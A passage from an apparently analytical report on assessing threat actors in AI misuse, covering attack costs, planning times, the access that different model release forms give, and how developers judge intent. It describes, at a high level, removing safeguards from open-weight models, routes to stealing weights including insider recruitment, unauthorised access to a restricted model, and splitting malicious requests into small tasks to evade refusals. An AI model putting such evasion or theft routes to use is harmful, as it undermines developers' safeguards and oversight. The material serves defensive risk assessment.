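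Even so, money problems came up in almost a third of the cases, and some recruits could not afford to travel for training. Low costs were also partly deliberate. ICCT (2017), a counter-terrorism research centre, reports that Islamic State and similar groups tried to keep attacks cheap so that poor supporters could take part.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost far more. The US government's 9/11 Commission estimated the cost at $400,000 to $500,000, of which about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts. It found that the hijackers spent money in the United States mainly on flight training, travel and living expenses, so its total includes costs that Oftedal left out.

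The 9/11 Commission's staff, quoted in Reason's *Terror on a Budget*, estimated that al-Qaeda had an annual budget of $30 million before the September 11 attacks and could easily have replaced a lost source of funding. The plot cost less than 2 per cent of one year's budget. An assessor who looked only at the cost of the attack would therefore underestimate the organisation's resources. Similarly, the cost of one hacking operation is a poor guide to the resources of the agency that runs it.

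Most of the plots in these records involved knives, guns, bombs or hijacked aircraft, so their costs are a poor guide to the cost of a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. One exception among the plots Oftedal mentions suggests that less familiar weapons cost more. Dhiren Barot, whose cell planned attacks in Britain and the United States, expected to need £70,000 (then about $128,000) for a bomb that would spread radioactive material. Police arrested him before he could test that estimate.

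Almost any of the European cells could have paid for a consumer subscription to a leading model, which Zhang puts at $20 to $100 a month in April 2026. Almost none could have afforded a dedicated computer cluster for retraining an open-weight model, which costs between $50,000 and $1 million.

### Preparation time and time undetected

The September 11 attackers' total spending was modest enough to fit within OC3 on RAND's scale, but they took longer than the several months that level allows. According to *Facilitating Disaster*, a CIA paper on the plot's finances, the financial activity began about two years before the attacks, with money for travel and meetings while the plot was still taking shape.

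Zhang reports figures on how long terrorists spent planning, taken from a 2017 analysis of the American Terrorism Study by Smith, Gruenwald and Damphousse. Of 1,360 cases between 1980 and 2016, only 272 had usable information about timing. Planning took less than a day in about 5 per cent of those 272 cases and no more than ten days in a fifth of them. Almost all the plots ended within three years.

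Zhang gives the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the cases, as 20 to 95 days. That conflicts with the taxonomy's own division of the cases into quarters at 20, 95 and 285 days. If those boundaries are right, the middle half took 20 to 285 days and the median was about 95. Someone testing an AI system who gave participants three months because that seemed to cover most plots would then be allowing for only about half of them.

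For cyberattacks, Zhang uses dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a computer system before someone detects them. The figures come from *M-Trends 2026*, a report by the security company Mandiant on break-ins it investigated. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42 per cent of intruders went unnoticed for a week or less, and about 12 per cent for more than six months.

The figure of about three months for terrorists measures preparation time, which ends when the attack begins or someone stops the plot, while the two weeks for hackers is dwell time. Dwell time starts only once the hacker has broken in, so it leaves out months spent studying the target or building tools. A hacker who prepared for a year and was caught the day after breaking in would have a dwell time of one day.

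Dwell time also depends on the victim, since better monitoring shortens it even if attackers are as patient as before. Preparation time depends more on the attacker, although police can also cut it short. Zhang explains that researchers measure different phases partly because of the evidence available. Court records and witnesses help them reconstruct a terrorist's preparations, while a hacker's preparations may leave almost no trace before the break-in.

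Both measures leave out people who were never caught. This probably affects dwell time more, because the most skilled intruders are the hardest to find. RAND reports that most campaigns by advanced attackers, such as state hacking groups, last for years before discovery, so a median of 14 days is little help in estimating how long an OC5 operation lasts. Zhang treats both datasets as rough guides and adds categories for operations lasting less than a day or less than a week, partly because AI may shorten the time attackers need.

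### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had far more money than the European cells, along with trained scientists and its own production facilities. Citing a 2016 study by Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, Zhang puts the cost of Aum's programme to make the nerve agent sarin at about $69 million in 2026 dollars. Even allowing for inflation, that is well above RAND's $10 million limit for an OC4 operation. But RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations at OC3, and Aum had far less skill and support than a leading state agency.

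Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed about 20 people and injured thousands, though the group had hoped to kill many more. It had planned to make sarin by the tonne, but its large production plant never worked as intended. For the subway attack, members hurriedly made an impure batch and released it crudely. The group also tried to make biological weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, but these attempts are not known to have killed anyone.

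The Madrid bombers killed more than 190 people on a tiny fraction of Aum's budget. Aum's figure covers a whole development programme, while Oftedal's figure for Madrid covers the direct expenses of a plot, but the gap is too large for differences in accounting to explain. The Madrid bombers used a proven type of weapon, while Aum spent its money trying to master unfamiliar and difficult ones.

Aum is therefore good evidence that money and scientific degrees do not guarantee a working weapon of mass destruction. Its members still had to turn laboratory knowledge into reliable production and an effective means of release. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that even state programmes had similar trouble.

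Aum did make a nerve agent and kill people with it, so the case does not show that such groups are harmless. It is also unclear how close the group was to doing worse, because the police raided its premises within days of the subway attack and ended the programme. Nor can one group's failure establish which missing ingredient mattered most. A modern AI system might have helped considerably if the main problem was poor technical advice, but better advice might have made little difference if the problem was haste, poor management or a lack of practice.

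## Access: from the public product to the model inside the company

Aum Shinrikyo had to build its own laboratories and factory, whereas someone who misuses an AI model can use what its developer has already paid to create. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

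Four protections can help prevent an actor from using a model for harm. The model's training may lead it to refuse, or separate filters may block the exchange. The developer may also monitor users, check their identities, and withdraw their access. Each form of access comes with a different set of these protections.

| Form of access | Refusals | Monitoring | Identity checks | Can the developer withdraw access? |
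|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | Training and filters | Yes | Usually light | Yes |
| Programming interface | Mostly the same | Yes | Usually light | Yes |
| Vetted-access programme | Reduced | Yes | Strict | Yes |
| Open weights | Users can remove them | No | No | No |
| Stolen weights | The thief can remove them | No | No | No |
| Internal use | Absent from some versions | By the company itself | Staff vetting | Yes, unless someone has copied the weights |

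These differences would matter to a hacker with modest skills and $10,000 who wants to break into phones through a flaw the manufacturer does not know about. Without AI, he can look for a flaw himself, which takes rare skill, or buy one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the type of device or software, so he could afford only the cheapest.

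### Public products and programming interfaces

If the hacker asks a consumer chatbot for such a flaw, it will probably refuse, and the developer may notice the request and close his account. A programming interface lets him connect the model to his own software and send thousands of requests automatically. These requests still go through the developer's computers, so the developer can filter them or block his access.

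OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives an indication of how well refusals work. In a test the company designed and ran itself, the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol, with its standard safeguards on, completed 1.5 per cent of requests for help with advanced attack techniques. The figure does not show how often a persistent attacker would eventually succeed.

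Every answer a model gives an ordinary user also reveals a little about its weights. Researchers have used this to recover one component of some OpenAI models through the normal API. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about how much further an attacker could take the method.

### Vetted access

Security staff often need the same help as attackers, because they have to find flaws before they can fix them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have had high refusal rates from leading models. Vetted-access programmes give a stronger or less restricted model only to approved users.

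Anthropic created Project Glasswing in April 2026 to provide Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, and named Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2 June 2026) said that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting access. According to *Project Glasswing*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for the model, automated classifiers monitor partners' use for signs of misuse but do not block it.

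OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to refuse less and perform better on some specialised tasks. On the same test of advanced requests, Sol completed 2.0 per cent through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent through Red. Removing the filters raised Sol's rate by only half a percentage point, so its trained refusals alone blocked nearly all the requests.

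The test measures willingness, and the two models differ less in ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into working attacks and at finding serious flaws that nobody had reported before. Sol scored higher on another test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes that result to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. Sol also scored higher on the standard version of a harder attack-building test. A user who moves from Blue to Red therefore gains some specialised ability, but the main change is that the model is more willing to answer.

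The answers could be very valuable to the hacker. OpenAI reports that it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, including a sequence that lets an untrusted app gain greater control of the phone. With Red access, the hacker might not need the skill to find such flaws or the money to buy one. He would probably achieve less than OpenAI's own staff, who ran the searches, because he might struggle to direct the model or check its findings.

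An outsider would first have to get access to the models. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, restricts what they may use the models for, requires legal attestations and monitors use. From 1 September 2026 it also required individual users to log in with a physical security key. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a related scheme in which firms such as Accenture and Cisco use the models on behalf of customers, who get the results but no direct access. This limits the number of organisations OpenAI has to vet, but an outsider could then deceive or recruit the firms' staff.

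Restrictions on access to Mythos Preview failed almost immediately. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it and were still using it regularly two weeks later. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where to find the model. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic told The Next Web that it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

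As far as these reports show, the group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access, though a developer can do this only to users it knows about. An assessor who looked only at the group's skills and budget might well have concluded that it could not reach one of the world's most closely restricted models.

### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them to any number of private computers. The developer can take down the original download but cannot find or delete the copies. RAND therefore sees no value in securing individual copies of a model after its public release.

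Everyone who uses a hosted model depends on the developer's computers, so access can be cut off for all of them. According to a notice on Anthropic's website, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A similar order could stop a company from distributing an open-weight model, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

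Open release greatly increases the number of actors an assessor has to consider. For a hosted model, the assessor can give less weight to people who would fail an identity check or fear leaving a record, but these people can use an open-weight model in private if they have or can rent suitable computers. The assessor also has to consider people who have no harmful plans today but may form them years later, when the same weights will still work.

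A published model can also become more capable than it was when the developer tested it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that small teams can improve such a model with relatively cheap techniques, such as further training or better software around it. A developer deciding whether to publish a model therefore has to consider what people might add to it later.

The hacker no longer has to pass any checks, because he can use an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed. Steph Guerra's team at RAND found that removing them is easy and cheap. The model will be weaker than the best closed ones, but that disadvantage may shrink if he can wait. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see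 its lead, but its forecast fits the estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year.

### Stolen weights

A thief with the weights of a leading model gets the same freedom from refusals and monitoring, without having to wait. RAND notes that running the model also takes computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and a thief may be able to work it out from them.

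Stealing the weights would be far beyond our hacker. A group capable of it may also have good reasons to keep the weights to itself, in which case only that group gains access. If the thief publishes them, the effect is the same as an open release. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral. An assessor therefore has to consider both the thief and anyone the thief might pass the weights to.

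The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that leading AI companies' security is roughly equivalent to SL3, which RAND designed to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not states. It argues that companies should protect riskier internal models against at least OC4 attackers, without waiting to raise security for everything else.

### Models inside the company

Employees may have access to models that no customer can use. "Helpful-only" models lack the usual trained refusals, so that researchers can measure what a model can do. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's use of a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of its help with virology protocols. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists other kinds, including "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. Others are given extra training on dangerous subjects to find out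 how much harm a released model could do.

Some of these versions may never go through a full safety evaluation, because the company made them for a small project and does not plan to release them. The essay recommends that companies keep an inventory of all their internal models and automatically sort them by risk, based on what each model can do, which company systems it can reach and what a malicious actor might do with it.

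A company can let staff use a model without giving them permission to copy it. RAND points out that most work with a model does not require open access to the full weights, so staff can send it questions through an interface that makes copying difficult. A researcher who can use a helpful-only model but not copy it could still ask it for attack tools, but the company's logs might record the conversation. If the researcher could copy the weights, they could use the model at home without being monitored.

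If the hacker worked at such a company, he might get the help he wanted without passing an outside vetting programme or spending any of his $10,000. He might also get it through a friend who works there, and the friend would take most of the risk.

### The gap between internal and public models

Insiders can also use new models before the public can. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues found evidence of only three weeks of testing by an outside evaluator, though OpenAI may have used the model for longer.

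Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April and gave Glasswing partners access. In June, Anthropic said it could not yet offer models with such abilities to the general public, because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. By then, insiders had had access for more than three months, while ordinary customers still had none.

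A similar situation arose at OpenAI in August 2026. Axios reports that the company delayed releasing its next model, Astra, after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Days later, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had assessed as below that level. For a time, OpenAI had at least three levels of hacking help: the public version of Sol, the less restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders, and Astra inside the company.

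Delaney and colleagues expect such gaps to widen if models start to speed up AI research substantially, because releasing them would help competitors. A risk assessment completed just before public release would then come after months of use by the company's own staff. Outsiders would also find it hard to know what insiders could do. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to report on those risks regularly, but companies have considerable discretion over what the reports contain.

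### RAND's catalogues of routes in

Anyone without authorised access must get it some other way. RAND's study of model weights lists 38 ways a thief might steal them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain algorithmic insights. Both lists use the same nine categories.

| Category | Routes to weights (2024) | Routes to insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
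| Compromising existing credentials, such as passwords | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks, including surveillance | 3 | 9 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 38 | 44 |

Human intelligence here means targeting people rather than machines, for example by bribing an employee or planting one. For most of the 38 routes to the model weights, RAND found evidence that someone had already used the method successfully against a computer system. It included a few others because experts considered them likely or said they knew of secret cases.

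The two lists differ most in surveillance, physical access and human intelligence (influencing staff), three categories that together contain 15 routes to weights but 25 to insights. These routes matter more for insights because insights can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. The totals don't measure how likely an attack is, and a real operation would usually combine several routes.

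Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 38 of their routes as inherited from the earlier study and six as new. The overlap is smaller than this suggests, because their list replaces several of the original routes with others. The counts are best read as a rough guide to where a company needs defences.

### What the experts said about human routes

Experts in the 2026 study considered human intelligence the highest-priority threat to insights. They rated it highly feasible for attackers at every level, from OC1 amateurs to OC5 state operations. One reason is that staff often give information away unintentionally, in conference talks or casual conversation, so an attacker may need little skill to obtain it.

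Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in May 2025, ten in person and ten in writing, and the researchers interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Only three of the twenty had expertise in human-intelligence attacks. The experts judged whether each route was feasible, yes or no, and the researchers combined these answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score might therefore mean that most experts thought a route was possible, rather than that an attempt would usually succeed. Elsewhere, the study describes the experts as rating routes from 1 to 5, which makes the meaning of the scores less clear. The appendix cited for the full results covers a different subject, so readers cannot check the scores for individual routes.

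The finding is also unlikely to hold equally for every route in the category. An amateur with $1,000 could start a conversation with a researcher at a conference, but could hardly train an agent for years and get him a job at an AI company, a method the study calls costly. Among the study's examples of routes open to attackers at all levels, only the risk from former employees comes from the human-intelligence category. Another example, tricking staff into helping, also depends on people, but the study classifies it under credentials.

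RAND's earlier experts had disagreed much more about the use of human intelligence to obtain model weights, though they generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. Only two of those 32 experts specialised in insider threats. The difference may be partly because a bribed employee can pass on an insight more easily than a set of weights.

Neither study measured how often such approaches succeed, and companies have little reason to publicise successes. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about frequency. They are better evidence that an outsider with little money or technical skill could gain inside access, since the Mythos Preview group apparently needed only one contractor.

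## Intent: what actors want and how assessors judge it

The forum members who gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor had one of the strongest hacking models in existence, but reportedly attacked nobody with it. Access alone doesn't give an actor a reason to attack, so an assessor estimating how likely an attempt is also has to judge what the actor wants, which is harder to observe than a budget or a login.

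### Motive, goal and resolve

An actor's motive is their reason for doing harm, such as money, espionage, ideology, grievance or power. Their goal is the result they are trying to bring about, such as theft, disruption or mass harm. Their resolve is how much money and time they will spend to achieve that goal, and how much risk of prison, death or lost support they will accept.

Assessors can go badly wrong if they guess one of these from another. In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, making 751 people ill but killing nobody. The group wanted power over the county government, and its goal was to keep other residents from voting in an election. An assessor who knew only that a religious group had used a biological agent might wrongly assume that it wanted to kill.

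Actors with different motives may also share a goal. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026), a Japanese news report on Google's findings, describes both spies and extortionists stealing companies' AI models and research. In one case, thieves took drug research and an in-house AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish them unless the organisation paid. A spy who stole the same files would probably have tried to keep the theft secret.

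Conversely, one motive can lead to many schemes. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. If one scheme had been blocked, the group would probably have switched to another.

Resolve matters because AI can reduce the time and effort an attack takes. As an invented example, suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack. Two would work on it for two years, ten for at least three months, and forty for at least a weekend. An AI system that cut the work from two years to three months would raise the number of people willing to finish it from two to ten, even if nobody's motive or goal had changed.

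### Statements, past acts and preparations

A stated purpose is most informative when the actor has no reason to deceive the audience. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one user gave the company's model, Claude, a standing instruction file that described an operation "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". Anthropic linked the account to United Arab Emirates officials with high confidence.

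A Russian procurement manager in the same report told others that a customer wanted German magnetometers for civilian biomedical work, but in briefings to his own director he described how to get round European trade controls.

What people say may reveal little about their intent. Alarming statements can be boasts, jokes or fiction, and competent actors may sound harmless because they know that AI companies are looking for signs of harm. Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests often indicate an unsophisticated user. Some users may not know the real purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of scientists who worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, believed that their research was basic or defensive.

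Scores that reward clear evidence of intent may underrate actors who hide it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a 0-to-100 scale that Anthropic uses to rank people who misuse its models for hacking. Up to 35 points depend on the actor, including how clear the intent is, how skilled the actor seems and what they do to avoid detection. A careful spy might lose points for hiding his purpose, though he could regain some for skill and evasion.

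Past acts are harder to fake than statements, but assessors can misread them. Anthropic found a user in Kenya who produced batches of 50 posts praising a government minister and attacking the opposition. The posts suggested a political motive, but the user also ran an identical process to advertise shops. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, and the user may have been working for whoever paid. Past acts also don't help assessors identify first-time offenders.

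Preparations can be the strongest evidence of intent. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software, test-fired a guided rocket and returned within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. An innocent explanation for that is hard to imagine. But preparing a weapon reveals less about whether or when someone will use it. Another user, whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military research, changed the default scenario in targeting software to 12 sites in Taiwan, but armed forces routinely plan for wars that their governments may never start.

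Preparations are hardest to interpret in biology. In one of Anthropic's cases, a customer of an account reseller used Claude to draft a grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The project aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's effect. Anthropic concludes that it cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such highly technical work.

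Actors can also split their preparations into parts that each look harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building surveillance software, but the safeguards worked less consistently when he divided the work into small tasks across several sessions.

Persistence after a ban is evidence of determination. Anthropic banned a reseller platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and the operator returned within days. His return shows that he was determined to keep selling access, but an assessor can infer little from it about what his customers wanted.

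Even a good signal of harmful intent produces mostly false alarms when that intent is rare. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10 million users intend serious harm. A filter that catches nine of them but also flags one innocent user in a thousand will produce about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people it flags will intend serious harm, so investigators need other evidence before they accuse anyone.

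### What the misuse reports record

AI companies have reported on hundreds of actors who misused their models, but they count them in different ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Guru and colleagues analyse 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's September 2026 report consists of case studies, including six of conventional weapons work and five of biological research. These figures can't be meaningfully added together, because a network may contain many accounts and a case may involve several organisations.

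Many of the actors wanted money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation, a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. In 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using more than 4,700 AI personas to pose as people on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Anthropic also disrupted suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. One of them claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he was extorting.

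The actors also include commercial rivals. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of covertly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, and attributes to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Google (2026) reported in February that private companies around the world had often tried to copy its models in a similar way. At that time, Google had seen no direct attacks on leading models by the advanced hacking groups that usually work for states.

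Governments and their contractors mostly sought information or influence. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, with a particular interest in Ukraine and military drones. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) reports Google's evidence that a Chinese-linked espionage group used language models to research targets and solve problems during a break-in. am730's *Google威脅情報報告*, a Hong Kong news summary of another Google report, adds that North Korean-linked actors used AI-generated identities to target cryptocurrency companies. It also reports that criminals and suspected spies used the same open-source attack tools, so the choice of tool was a poor guide to motive.

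OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. One blamed data centres for rising American electricity bills, and the other criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no engagement. OpenAI thinks the operators of the first cluster probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients. If so, the operators may have wanted only their wages, while the clients had a political aim. An assessor should record both motives, because the clients could hire others if the operators left.

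OpenAI inferred these aims from the users' prompts and from work reports they uploaded for editing. Similarly, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help discredit Japan's prime minister and to edit status reports about a much wider campaign. Such work reports are unusually good evidence of intent because their writers prepared them for managers who already knew the purpose.

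Anthropic says it does not claim that the five sets of researchers in its published biology cases intended harm. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Who the reports miss

A provider can report only the misuse it catches among its own users. Someone running an open-weight model at home will not appear in any of these reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that actors may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, so each company may see only part of the operation. Some cases are discovered only through luck or cooperation. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scammers after a lead from WhatsApp, and Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI.

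If 1,000 scammers and 100 spies misuse a model, and the provider catches half the scammers but only one spy in 20, its records will contain 500 scammers and five spies. Scammers will seem 100 times as common as spies when they are only ten times as common.

Published cases are a further selection from those detected. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found, and do not represent typical misuse. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Careless actors are probably caught more often, and unusual ones are more likely to be chosen as case studies. Nobody outside the companies can tell how far these biases offset each other.

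Trends are also difficult to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts posing at least a medium risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of their study to 56 per cent in the second. They think users were asking for more help inside networks they had already broken into, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The risk score also combines the actor's profile with the model's contribution and the likely damage, so the rise is not direct evidence of worse intentions.

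The reports are therefore good evidence that particular motives exist but poor evidence of how common they are. The reports are weakest on mass-casualty attacks. If they contain no clear case, nobody may have tried, or those who tried may have used another model or hidden their purpose well.

### Why groups seek or avoid mass casualties

Research on terrorism provides some evidence that does not depend on AI companies. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), the RAND analyst Brian Jenkins argued that terrorists generally wanted a large audience more than many deaths. A group seeking independence or a change of government needs supporters, money and perhaps a place in negotiations. Indiscriminate killing could deprive it of all of these and provoke a harsher response from the state.

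Later attacks weakened this argument, and Jenkins came to think that many terrorists now wanted both a large audience and many deaths. Bruce Hoffman argued in *Inside Terrorism* (1998) that religious terrorists may regard violence as a sacred duty and feel less need to win over the public. Aum Shinrikyo fits this description in part, since its leader prophesied a war that would end the world. Alongside this apocalyptic motive, the group seems to have had a more immediate, tactical aim in attacking the Tokyo subway, which was to disrupt an expected police raid.

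Even groups that accept mass killing may limit it. In a 2005 letter, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, warned the head of its Iraqi branch that attacks on Shia civilians and filmed executions were reducing Muslim support for al-Qaeda. Contagious biological weapons create a further problem for groups with a community to protect, because the disease could spread to their own people.

Asal and Rethemeyer's 2008 study examined 395 terrorist organisations active between 1998 and 2005. Fewer than half killed anyone in that period, and only 28 killed more than 100 people. Religious groups tended to be deadlier than others. These figures do not show how many of the less deadly groups chose restraint and how many lacked the means to kill more.

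Much of the pressure to avoid mass killing comes from supporters, members and allies. A person acting alone may have none of these, and AI may be particularly useful to someone who has no organisation to supply expertise. But a lone attacker also has nobody to keep him working when the project becomes tedious or frightening.

### Rare intent and a larger able group

Some assessors think mass-casualty attacks are rare mainly because few people intend to carry them out. People with the necessary skills have usually spent years building careers, have a lot to lose, and work among colleagues who might notice something wrong. If AI doesn't change what people intend, these assessors expect it to add fairly little danger.

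Their opponents reply that rare intent has been enough protection only because so few people were able to act on it. They assume that AI will greatly enlarge the able group, and that the people it adds will be about as likely as anyone else to want mass harm. The expected number of dangerous actors is then:

expected actors = number of able people × share of them with the intent

Suppose one person in a million has the intent. If 10,000 people can act on it, the expected number of dangerous actors is 0.01. If AI raises the number who can act to 1,000,000, the expected number is 1. If people form the intent independently of each other, the chance that at least one such actor exists rises from about 1 per cent to about 63 per cent.

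This calculation also assumes that able people are as likely to have the intent as anyone else. The table relaxes that assumption. All the numbers are invented, and in every case AI adds 990,000 people to the original 10,000.

| Assumption about intent | Expected actors before AI | Expected actors after AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million in both groups | 0.01 | 1 | 100 times |
| Existing experts are a tenth as likely to have it | 0.001 | 0.991 | 991 times |
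| Newly able people are a tenth as likely to have it | 0.01 | 0.109 | About 11 times |
| Newly able people are five times as likely to have it | 0.01 | 4.96 | 496 times |

After AI, existing experts are only 1 per cent of the able group, so their restraint makes little difference to the total. Evidence that virologists rarely become terrorists is therefore only weak reassurance once many other people can do what virologists do. The newcomers' intentions matter far more. They might be mostly students and professionals with careers to protect, as in the third row. But people who already want to cause harm have a special reason to seek AI's help, which could bring the total closer to that in the fourth row.

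The sceptics have a better objection, which is that the figure of 1,000,000 may be too high. Causing mass harm requires practical work, and the 2025 laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that the models of the time had enabled many novices to do that work. If AI had made only 20,000 people capable of mass harm, the expected number of actors in the first row would be 0.02. Much of this dispute about intent therefore depends on how much AI increases capability.

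Not everyone with both intent and ability makes an attempt. Some lack the resolve, some fear prison, and others choose a knife or a vehicle because it is simpler. The share of actors with intent can also change. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that the incentive to secretly tamper with AI models grows as governments rely on AI for more important work. They think states are unlikely to sabotage AI systems at current levels of capability, but expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons. An estimate of intent based on today's incentives could therefore become outdated while the model is still current.

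### Assuming a determined actor

Many assessments avoid these problems by assuming that someone will want to do the harm. Some of the company policies that Zhang collected do this. The AI company G42 refers to "even a determined actor", and Meta says it models "competent, incentivized adversaries". Whether AI systems themselves have intentions is a separate question.

Assuming harmful intent is reasonable because a developer can test what a model does before release but cannot survey the intentions of everyone who might use it. Intentions can also change faster than the skills and equipment needed to act on them. The case for this assumption is strongest for open-weight models, since their release cannot be reversed.

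An assessor who assumes that every attack will be attempted, without estimating how often, can't compare threats properly. Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, succeed half the time and take $10,000 on each success. The expected loss is $5 million a year. Suppose also that an attack on a power grid has a 1 in 100 chance of being attempted in a given year, a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding if attempted, and a cost of $10 billion if it succeeds. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, which makes it twice as serious as the fraud. If the assessor instead assumes one determined attempt at each, the expected losses become $5,000 for the fraud and $1 billion for the grid attack, which then appears 200,000 times as serious. A company that followed those figures would spend almost nothing on preventing fraud.

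Treating every user as a determined attacker would also block much legitimate research. For advanced biology, Anthropic therefore offers the strongest capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. This replaces some guesswork about what users want with checks on who they are and where they work, though a trusted institution may still employ someone with harmful aims.

Assessors who treat intent as fixed also cannot account for measures that reduce it. Prosecution may deter potential attackers, and early help may stop an aggrieved employee from turning against the company, but both appear worthless in a model where the attacker is always determined. Developers can avoid this problem by assuming intent when they set minimum safeguards against irreversible harm, and estimating it when they decide which threats to investigate and which preventive measures to fund.

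## Actor profiles: how the attributes are combined

A developer that assumes a determined attacker must also decide how skilled, rich and patient that attacker is. An actor profile combines these assumptions. It might describe a lone microbiology student with no money and six months to spare, or a state programme with hundreds of staff. Profiles in developers' safety policies have the most practical effect because they help determine when a company must add safeguards.

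### Actors in developers' safety policies

A typical threshold in these policies specifies an actor, a harm and an amount of help. If the company changes the actor, the same model may move above or below the threshold.

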